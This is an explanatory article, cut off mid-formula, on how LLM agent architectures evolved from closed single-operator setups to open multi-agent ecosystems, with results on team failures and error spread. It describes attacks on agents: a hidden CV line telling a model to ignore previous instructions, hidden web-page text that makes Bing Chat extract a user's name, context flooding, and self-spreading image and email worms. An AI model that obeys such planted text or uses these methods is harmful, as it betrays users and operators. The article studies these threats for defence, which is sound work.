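# From closed single-model frameworks to open ecosystems of LLM agents: how the architecture changed and what it means for safety

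## What makes an agent system closed or open

Since 2022, the term "AI agent" has usually meant a large language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on things outside itself, such as by searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. Early agent systems had one model and one operator. By 2026, agents also call tools that other companies maintain, and some exchange messages with agents that work for someone else. An operator can inspect and switch off its own software but not other people's, and much of the safety of these systems depends on that difference.

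### Model, context, tool and agent

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of writing, and the model then produces output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. By itself it cannot open a file or look anything up, and it keeps no record of one exchange when the next begins. Any information it needs about the current task must be in its context, which is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. In a working agent, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, perhaps a few documents, the results of earlier steps and the model's own earlier output, and each piece may have a different author.

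A tool is any function, service or data source that an agent can call, including another agent. The context contains a short description of each tool. To call one, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs in a set format. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Some tools only fetch information, while others change something in the world. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists this difference among the factors that determine how much harm an agent can do.

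No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that pays supplier invoices, and an invoice for $4,400 arrives by email. The model first outputs a plan to find the matching purchase order, then a call to the company's order database. The software runs the query and adds the result, forty chairs at $110 each, to the context. The amounts match, so in the next round the model calls the supplier register for a bank account number, and in the round after that it calls the payment tool. A confirmation comes back and the loop ends. If the database had held no matching order, the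 next plan might have been to search under the supplier's name or to write to the purchasing department. The loop is useful because programmers don't have to write those branches in advance, but this also means nobody can list beforehand everything the assistant will do.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The invoice entered the same context as the company's instructions. This sharing makes prompt injection possible, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction.

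SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine handles commands and stored data differently, and a properly built query guarantees that the engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such distinction, because they only process a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

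Developers label text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in models' internal activity. They placed identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. Then they gave the models text whose wording and label disagreed. When a passage sounded like a user's request but was labeled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. This suggests that these models relied more on style than on labels to identify who was speaking.

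*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on these attacks, reports that the field now broadly agrees that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it in practice. This judgement is about current models, and nobody has proved it for every possible design. Researchers are still working on ways to let a model use a document's contents without letting the document change its goals or permissions.

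A fraudulent invoice is a prompt injection only if its text acts as instructions to the model. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a false account number and the assistant pays it, the assistant has followed the company's instructions using false data, much as a careless clerk might. But if the invoice contains a line in white type saying that the purchase order check does not apply to this supplier, and the model skips the check, an outsider has written part of the instructions.

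### Three tests

Whether a system is closed or open depends on who controls each component, who may join, and who can see and stop the whole.

In a closed framework, a single operator chooses and controls every model, tool and connection, and can read every log and shut everything down. A closed team is several agents working together inside such a framework. The invoice company, for example, might have one agent that extracts the figures, another that checks them and a third that pays, with an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among others and combines their results) above them. In an open ecosystem, agents, tools and data belonging to different owners connect to each other. Newcomers can join without the consent of everyone already there, and no party controls or sees the whole system.

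Whether an agent system is closed or open does not depend on the number of agents. Fifty agents run by one operator form a closed system, while even a single agent is partly open if it calls a tool run by an unknown third party.

These are matters of degree, and the same system can be closed by one test and open by another. Many companies rent a model that runs on its developer's machines, so even a fairly closed framework may contain a part that its operator cannot inspect. Reid and colleagues still place such a system under one organisation's governance, reasoning that the organisation has authority over the system even where a vendor operates part of it. An online marketplace may be strict about who joins but give its members no view of each other's agents. A company that installs an outside tool chooses the tool but does not control how its owner later changes it.

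An agent system can be open or closed in this sense whether or not its models have open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, are publicly available for download. A hospital could run such a model in a closed framework, on its own servers with no outside connection. An open ecosystem could also consist entirely of agents whose model weights are kept secret.

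### Tiers of governance and levels of construction

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to minimum common governance, meaning the least governance that binds any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It trusts the agents because it deployed them itself and knows where each one came from. An insurer's internal pipeline for processing claims is a typical example.

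Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept a common set of rules. The participants may draw up the rules themselves, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. A contract sets out the participants' obligations to each other, and shared infrastructure, such as common message formats and a system of identities, supports the contract. Trust is mediated because each participant relies on the framework and has little direct knowledge of the others. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both.

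In an open environment, no central body governs the participants. An organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all, so it has no basis for trust without verification. Participants can still adopt voluntary standards and build public infrastructure to support them, but anyone deploying an agent in this environment is advised to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

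In this scheme, an "organisation" is any unit with its own governing authority, even a division or a team, so agents of two departments in one firm can fall under federated governance.

Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, also count three levels, but they sort systems by how developers build them. The lowest level is the single agent. The middle level is the closed multi-agent system, in which developers build a group of agents within a unified framework under central control and assume that the agents trust one another. The highest level is the interoperable multi-agent system, in which agents from different developers work together across frameworks and need infrastructure that doesn't rely on any participant behaving well.

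The two schemes match fairly well. Wibowo and Polyzos divide their top level, interoperability, into a federated kind for enterprises that trust each other and an open kind for the decentralised web, so the upper two tiers of Reid and colleagues both fit inside it. A closed multi-agent system normally falls under singular governance.

A single agent is harder to classify. Reid and colleagues study interactions between agents and take the failures of single agents as background. Their tiers depend on what binds one agent to another, so connecting an outside tool that is not itself an agent need not move a system up a tier. In the other scheme, a single agent is on the bottom level whatever it connects to, although Wibowo and Polyzos discuss counterfeit tools from public repositories as a risk at that level. Under the three tests, the system becomes more open as soon as the company connects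 the tool, because the company no longer controls every component. The tests are more useful for tracing a failure through a system, while the governance tiers are better for deciding which organisation has the authority to act.

### The invoice assistant, closed and then open

Two questions apply to any version of the assistant. Where can a failure begin, and which links can then spread it?

Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, treat every interface where an agent receives or sends information as a trust boundary, a point where information or authority passes between parts that should not trust each other by default. An agent has such boundaries with its user, the documents and web pages it reads, its memory, its tools and other agents. Memory needs particular care because a false entry can affect tasks long after the exchange that produced it. Reid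 and colleagues count as a link between agents any channel through which one affects another, including messages and files that one agent writes and another later reads.

In the closed version, the company runs the agents that extract invoice data, check invoices and pay them. It owns the order database, the supplier register and a memory of past invoices, and it decides which payments need a manager's approval. A closed framework excludes outside components and participants, but it can still take in outside text. Here, outsiders write the invoices, so prompt injection is still possible. Failures can also occur without an attacker, for example if the model misreads an amount or calls the right tool with the wrong input.

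Now the company adds a service, run by another firm, that checks whether a bank account belongs to the supplier. The assistant reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The service may well catch some fraud, but it also puts text from that firm into the assistant's context, both in the tool's description and in every answer the tool returns.

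Finally, the assistant begins to negotiate early-payment discounts with the supplier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. The supplier's agent has a different principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for), and that principal would prefer a smaller discount. This version is slightly ahead of practice. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2026 agents from the company Pactum were already negotiating with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but humans still negotiated for the suppliers.

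| Version | Where a failure can begin | Links it can travel along | Who can see it and stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed team | The company's instructions; the model's output; the text of an invoice; an outdated order or supplier record; a false entry in memory | From the invoice through the extracting, checking and paying agents to the bank; from memory to later invoices | The company, until the money leaves |
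| With the outside checking service | Any of these, and also the service's description, its answers, or a change its owner makes | From the service to the assistant, and to the service's other customers; from the company to the service, which receives supplier data | The company sees what it sends and receives, and can disconnect; only the provider sees inside the service |
| With the supplier's agent as well | Any of these, and also the supplier's instructions, model, tools or memory; an impostor posing as the supplier; a term that the two sides understand differently | Between the two agents in both directions; onward to the supplier's own tools and to agents of its other customers | Each company sees and can stop its own side, and neither has a record of the whole |

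If the company and the supplier have a standing agreement that covers their agents, the last version falls under federated governance. If the assistant finds unknown suppliers on the internet and negotiates with whichever agents respond, it operates in an open environment.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, which is hard to reconcile with their warning about suppliers and customers. If a supplier hands its side of the exchange to an independently governed agent, a system built to deal with a human starts dealing with that agent, and the invoice company might notice only that replies now arrive within seconds.

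## One model in a loop, then teams inside one program, 2022 to 2025

### From ReAct to AutoGPT

The invoice assistant's cycle of planning, calling a tool and reading the result goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), which combined reasoning and acting in language models. Until then, researchers had mostly studied the two separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers but cannot look anything up along the way. Other systems had a model choose actions without writing out any reasoning between them.

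In ReAct's notation, the context at step t is the record of observations (o) and actions (a) so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the model uses that record to choose its next action. ReAct adds plain language to the possible actions. A sentence of reasoning changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context, and later steps can use it. Yao and colleagues did this without extra training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a large Google model, and the model continued the pattern.

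For factual questions, the model's only tool was a narrow interface to Wikipedia. It could request the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. ReAct beat chain-of-thought prompting at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that draw on several articles (27.4% against 29.4%).

Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the runs on these questions by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought prompting but none of ReAct's, because ReAct had access to a source. The loop added other kinds of failure, however. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

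ReAct's loop became the standard design, although researchers dispute why it worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's success in a text-based household game to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let outside companies offer their services as tools. The model in the loop could now do many more tasks, such as searching for flights or filling a grocery basket. By the three tests this was already a step towards openness, although OpenAI decided which plugins to admit. OpenAI retired plugins in 2024.

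AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released the same month, had more ordinary tools but ran longer. The user typed a few goals, and the program kept calling OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan and act until the model's output marked the work as finished. By default the user had to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step. Users soon complained of runs that kept repeating the same steps, much as ReAct's had.

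### The safety approach for one model and one operator

The usual safety approach in these years had three parts. Developers tested a model before release and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Operators added separate filters for what users typed and what the model produced. If something still went wrong, a single operator had the logs, could shut the system down, and could be held responsible for the result.

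This worked very well for the Wikipedia agent because its tool could only read, Yao and colleagues stopped unfinished runs after five or seven steps, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer. AutoGPT in continuous mode had none of these limits.

Even a single agent was never entirely one party's responsibility. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that the company providing the model and the developer building the agent have to share it. The developer has to vet outside data and add safeguards beyond the model for when the model fails.

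They also point out that a safeguard written into the prompt can disappear. A context has a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, some software drops the oldest text, which may include the safety instructions. In an attack they call context flooding, someone chats harmlessly until those instructions are gone, then makes the harmful request. Software can prevent this by pinning the instructions so they always stay in the context.

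### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Tests of single answers can also be misleading about how an agent performs on long tasks. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the 50-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

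Neither assumption holds for real agents. Most importantly, an agent can notice and repair an error. If it catches a share c of its errors in time, the chance that a step leaves no lasting damage rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c), so catching half of its errors has the same effect as making half as many. With p at 99%, an agent that catches half its errors finishes 50 steps about 78% of the time, and one that catches 90% finishes about 95% of the time.

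How many errors an agent can catch depends on the task. If the invoice assistant mistypes an order number, the database returns nothing and the model can try again. But if it pays the wrong account, the bank's confirmation looks the same as it would for a correct payment.

Errors aren't independent either, because a misread figure stays in the context and later steps build on it. If the 1% is an average over all steps and errors cluster this way, more than 60% of runs will contain no errors, and the runs with errors will contain several.

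Wibowo and Polyzos discuss reflection, a form of self-correction in which a model criticises its own output and then revises it. Weaker models write poor critiques or fail to act on good ones. A critique is also text in the model's context, so an attacker who can supply feedback, for example that a plan is too cautious, may get the model to remove its own safeguards. Checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as running the code it wrote, are harder to manipulate.

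For these reasons, 60% is a poor forecast for any particular agent. But the calculation shows why a model with excellent scores on single questions could still be unreliable in a program like AutoGPT.

### A closed loop that reads outside text

Compounding errors are accidental, but outsiders can also cause failures on purpose. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed this in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in February 2023, a month before plugins and AutoGPT appeared. They called the method indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the model will later read it, rather than talking to the model directly.

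One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions on a web page in text too small to see, and Bing Chat followed them. In one demonstration, it pressed the user for their real name and then offered a link that would send the name to the attacker.

They also built test applications with search, email and memory tools. Planted text made the model fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, store the attack in memory so that it returned in a later session, and forward it by email to other people's assistants. The paper showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

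This was a serious problem for the safety approach of the time. Testers had mostly posed as hostile users, and input filters screened what the user typed. Here the user was the victim and had typed nothing wrong. The framework was closed by all three tests, but restricting who may use a system does not control what text it reads.

### Roles, handoffs and topologies

During 2023, developers began to split work among several agents inside one program, partly because agents can work in parallel and each needs only its own part of the material in its context. Developers also hoped that specialized agents would make fewer errors and that reviewing agents would catch the rest.

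If a writer agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and a reviewer agent misses a fifth of errors on average, only 2% of tasks go out wrong, provided the writer's errors are no harder than average to spot. When both agents are copies of one model with different instructions, they may misread a requirement in the same way, and the reviewer may then miss the resulting error.

CAMEL, which Guohao Li and colleagues published in March 2023, had two agents. One played a user and gave instructions, and the other played an assistant and carried them out. A person supplied only the idea and the two roles, such as a stock trader and a programmer. Li and colleagues reported that the agents sometimes swapped roles, or got stuck thanking each other and saying goodbye.

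MetaGPT, from later that year, imitates a software company. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes it as an assembly line whose agents follow the written procedures of human jobs. A product manager writes requirements, an architect turns them into a design, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. Each agent hands the next a written specification instead of a long chat.

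Microsoft's AutoGen leaves more of the design to developers. They define the agents, decide which agents exchange messages and when the conversation ends, and can include a human in it. A later version is called AG2.

A team's topology is the pattern of who passes messages to whom. In a chain, like MetaGPT's, each agent works on what the previous one hands over, so an early mistake reaches every later agent unless one of them questions it. In a star, all messages go through an orchestrator. Cemri and colleagues built such a team for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a supervisor and one agent for each app. The supervisor can compare what the other agents send, but if it misunderstands the task, so does the whole team. In a mesh, every agent can message every other, so any of them can object, but the same wrong message can also reach them all. Five agents need four links in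 a chain or a star and ten in a full mesh.

All of these are closed teams, run by one operator.

### How teams failed

Cemri and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley, studied how agent teams failed in practice. They began with 150 traces from five frameworks. Each trace is a complete record of a team's run, and the average length was more than 15,000 lines. Six experts read the traces and drew up categories from the failures they found, without starting from a preset list. To make the definitions usable, three annotators independently labelled small batches of traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

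The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general assistance. Because there were too many to read by hand, OpenAI's o1 model labelled them using the experts' definitions and examples. On traces that people had also labelled, its agreement with them (kappa) was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported. The shares below are therefore fairly good but imperfect estimates.

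| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%); breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

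*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the figures 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from a smaller set of just over 200 traces.

Many of these failures can also occur with a single agent. ReAct, which had only one agent, already tended to repeat finished steps. The largest item under misalignment between agents is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which by definition happens within one agent. Withholding information from another agent (0.85%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) were rare.

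Failures between agents could be very simple. In one AppWorld run, the agent in charge of the phone app had documentation showing the required username format. It didn't pass this on to the supervisor, which didn't ask for it, and the task failed after repeated failed logins.

The evidence on reviewers is mixed. Systems with an explicit reviewer role, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev (another simulated software company), generally had fewer failures. But many reviewers made only superficial checks, even when prompted to be thorough. ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and passed review but did not work properly, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%. Clearer role descriptions raised it by 9.4%, with the same model and the same user request. They conclude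 that much of the trouble comes from how people organise these teams, and conjecture that better models alone won't remove it. The two experiments support the conclusion about organisation, but success rates stayed low after both changes, and neither experiment tested a better model.

*EAIR* (2026), a later study of interaction risks in business systems, looked more closely at handoffs. It used an auditing agent running on a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine 100 of the same traces without seeing their labels. Across frameworks, the auditor repeatedly found cases where an agent was unsure of something or had made an error, the doubt got lost in the handoff, and the next agent treated the claim as established fact or independent confirmation. The auditor had to cite evidence in the trace for each finding, so readers can check its findings, but it may still have misinterpreted the evidence.

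The 2026 survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* lists four ways a handoff can go wrong: information is missing, a reference changes meaning, the content gets distorted, or the receiving agent can't carry out the request.

Discussion among agents can also make an answer worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, an agent gave up a correct minority view because its peers criticized it. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident figure because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, so they don't show how often discussion does harm.

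Outsiders can do such research only where they can read the messages. Cemri and colleagues also tried Manus, a commercial agent, and could score its finished programs. They left it out of the dataset because they could not get full traces, which its operator could presumably have read.

### Teams against a single agent

Cemri and colleagues studied only teams, so their data cannot show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks. A study by researchers at Google and several universities, first posted in December 2025, made that comparison. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises the study's original design, which covered 180 combinations of model, team structure and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An enlarged version has 260 combinations and six sets of tasks.

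The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and the program combines their answers. A centralised team is a star, with an orchestrator connected to each worker. A decentralised team is a mesh whose members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers communicate with each other. All five setups had the same tools and a similar total compute budget, so each team member got less compute than the single agent.

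| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

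Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third looks at the market. Every kind of team did far better on it than a single agent. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so little of the work can be divided, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on web research and office tasks. Across the first four sets, centralised teams averaged 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. The last two sets had only 20 tasks each, too few for small differences to mean much.

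All the systems had equal budgets, but a single agent took about 7 turns on average, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. The researchers attribute much of the loss in PlanCraft to messages using up computation that the agents needed for thinking. A company that paid for a larger team budget might see smaller losses.

The study offers fairly encouraging evidence that agents can catch each other's errors. Factual error rates were on average 22.7% lower in teams where an orchestrator or peers could check the work, but 4.6% higher in independent teams, where nobody could. Centralised teams were especially good at avoiding omissions, in which an agent leaves out something already established. But teams also fail in a way that a single agent can't, when members misunderstand a message or disagree about who is doing what. These coordination failures were rare in centralised teams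 (1.8%) and much more common in hybrids (12.4%).

People often quote two other numbers from this work, that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and Liu define amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but that definition doesn't fit the results. A single agent failed on about 53% of the tasks in the first four sets, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Independent teams failed on about 63%, or 1.2 times as often.

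The current version of the study separates task-level from trace-level amplification. Task-level amplification compares how often a team and a single agent fail at the whole task, and it is about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, so they measure errors within the record of a run, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Citing 17.2 as the factor by which teams multiply failed tasks overstates that factor more than tenfold. A team can make an error during a run and still deliver a correct answer, and trace-level amplification had no statistically significant relation to success after controlling for other features of the teams.

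### What newer models have changed

Cemri and colleagues collected most of their traces from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the failures of that period came more from the models than from the teams. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse, a framework that recruits a team for each task, on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures occurred because the model's output was in the wrong format. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

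Teams also add less as models get stronger. The scaling study's best-supported finding is that extra agents help little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The software repair results fit this finding, since single agents were already above that level and no kind of team beat them on average.

The researchers then used web research tasks to test three models that were not part of the original analysis. With GPT-5.2, a single agent scored 45% and the best team 48%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% alone to 50% in a team, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Teams of newer models can therefore still be worthwhile where one agent struggles, but choosing the right team is harder. The study's formula for predicting the best structure had been right for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but for each of these three models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would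 be best. As of December 2026, these models are about a year old.

All the teams in these two studies worked for one operator. Cemri and colleagues drew their failure categories from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares those categories with failures among agents that have different principals and keep some information private. Some kinds of failure are much the same in both settings. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse when the agents have different principals. Still others are not in the earlier list, such as when nobody finds out that another party's agent could have done the job.

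## How errors and hostile instructions spread between agents, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got one email assistant to forward an attack to another. In 2024, researchers began to measure propagation, the passing of an error or hostile instruction from one component to the next. They wanted to know how far a single bad input could travel and what would stop it.

### Three demonstrations from 2024

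Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text, and differed only in their assigned names and personalities. Each agent kept a small album of recent images. In every round, half the agents asked a question about an image from their album, and the agent that answered added the image to its own. The researchers put one specially made image into one album. Without further intervention, nearly all the agents were producing harmful output after 27 to 31 rounds.

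A large population of agents gives little protection against exponential spread. By the researchers' formula, the image would need only about 14 more rounds to reach a billion agents than to reach a million, if every exposure succeeds and no agent ever loses the image.

Gu and colleagues also worked out when the harmful image would stop spreading. In their model, an agent carrying the image passes it on with probability β when it asks a question about it, and loses it with probability γ each round. Carriers ask questions only half the time, so while few agents have the image, each carrier produces about β/2 new carriers per round. The image spreads if β/2 is greater than γ and otherwise disappears. In the simulation, an agent recovered only when newer images pushed the harmful one out of its album. They left open how to build a practical defence that keeps β/2 at or below γ.

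Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and look up old ones when drafting emails. They named their attack Morris II after a 1988 internet worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A hostile message made an assistant copy that message, along with private details from its user's mail, into the emails it wrote. About one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant.

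The victim didn't have to open an attachment or click a link, but as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the application had to store, retrieve and process the hostile message automatically. Cohen and colleagues wrote the application themselves and filled it with old emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. They showed that such a worm was feasible, but nobody has observed theirs on public email systems. A 2026 worm experiment on OpenClaw, a personal agent, came closer to software that people use.

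The third demonstration, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), tested the kind of agent teams developers were then building. The agents were arranged in a chain. The first read an email, PDF or web page containing hostile text, and the others worked on what it produced. Depending on the design, each agent saw either all earlier messages or only some of them. When agents saw only some, hostile text that did not replicate itself rarely got past the second agent. Self-replicating text could travel much further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when agents saw everything, because a single agent failing to pass it on stopped the spread.

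In these tests, attacks succeeded more often on teams that used the more capable GPT-4o than on teams that used the older GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring them. Attacks on GPT-3.5 failed more often because it often copied the text incorrectly or could not carry out the harmful task.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which GPT-4o agents met in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. The agents recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by importance. When the hostile text was tested without an inflated importance score, the agents stopped recalling it and the infection soon died out.

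### Why a message can carry an attack

All three demonstrations work because one agent's output becomes part of another agent's context. A language model has no firm division between instructions and data, a failure that *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "instruction boundary collapse". This is harder to deal with in teams because messages between agents are often supposed to contain instructions. An orchestrator tells workers what to do, and a reviewer tells a writer what to change. A filter that blocked every instruction from another agent would also stop the team from working.

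In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against a team of six agents that analysed financial filings. The agents had written orders to refuse unauthorised requests, but 31% of attacks sent through messages between agents still made an agent act outside its permitted role. The rate was 43% for hostile text in tool results and 19% for text typed by a user. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported the highest rate for each attack, so a typical model would do somewhat better, and newer ones may do better still.

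Ordinary errors, such as a misread invoice amount, spread by the same route without any instruction, and they can be harder to spot than worms. A worm has to be copied more or less intact, so Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and its output. In their tests, it caught every worm and falsely flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. A filter of this type would probably miss a wrong figure, which can spread through paraphrases or as a hidden input to a calculation.

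### Which teams withstand a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied how well teams of agents perform when one makes mistakes. They tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without warning the other agents, they either rewrote one agent's role description so that it made subtle errors or altered its messages before the others received them.

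| Structure | Systems tested | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: one agent directs or judges others that also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat (a mesh) | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear (a chain) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which usually receives several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. But they tested only two systems of each kind, so other differences between the systems may account for part of the result.

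In the main tests, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was always a subordinate, so the 5.5% figure shows that a hierarchy copes well with a faulty subordinate but is little evidence of how it copes with a faulty manager. A smaller test suggests that faults higher up are worse. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on programming tasks when its engineer was faulty, but only 22.0 when the fault was in its product manager, which decides what the engineer should build.

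The type of work mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% on programming but only 4.7% on translation, where a small error changes the score less. Agents were better at catching broken syntax than code that ran but did the wrong thing. A false comment that a bug had been fixed could also lead them to accept code that still contained it.

Planted errors sometimes improved the result. An obvious mistake could lead another agent to request a correction, and the faulty agent then fixed an older mistake along with the planted one.

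Huang and colleagues made two changes that helped the weaker structures. They told every agent to challenge doubtful messages, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Altering one agent's role description had cut Self-collaboration's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two changes together brought it back to 75.0.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Huang and colleagues compared results at the end of a task, while *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics from the study of epidemics to model how a single false claim spreads between agents during the task. The claim might be, for example, that a supplier has changed its bank account. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

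The model has four ingredients:

- **sᵢ(t)**, the adoption probability, is the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average over all agents is the coverage, S(t).
- **β** is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to one reader in one round. It describes a single contact, unlike the amplification factors in the scaling study.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round, whether by checking, correcting itself or forgetting.
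- **A**, the adjacency matrix, is a table of who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not.

Suppose agent i has not yet adopted the claim. Agent j has adopted it with probability sⱼ(t), so i picks it up from j this round with probability βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t) and does not with probability 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). If contacts are independent in the model, multiplying the 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t) terms for all of i's sources gives the chance that i picks up the claim from none of them. One minus that product is the chance that i picks it up from at least one.

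This new adoption is possible only if i hasn't already adopted the claim, which has probability 1 − sᵢ(t). If it has, it keeps the claim with probability 1 − δ. Adding the two cases gives the update rule:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

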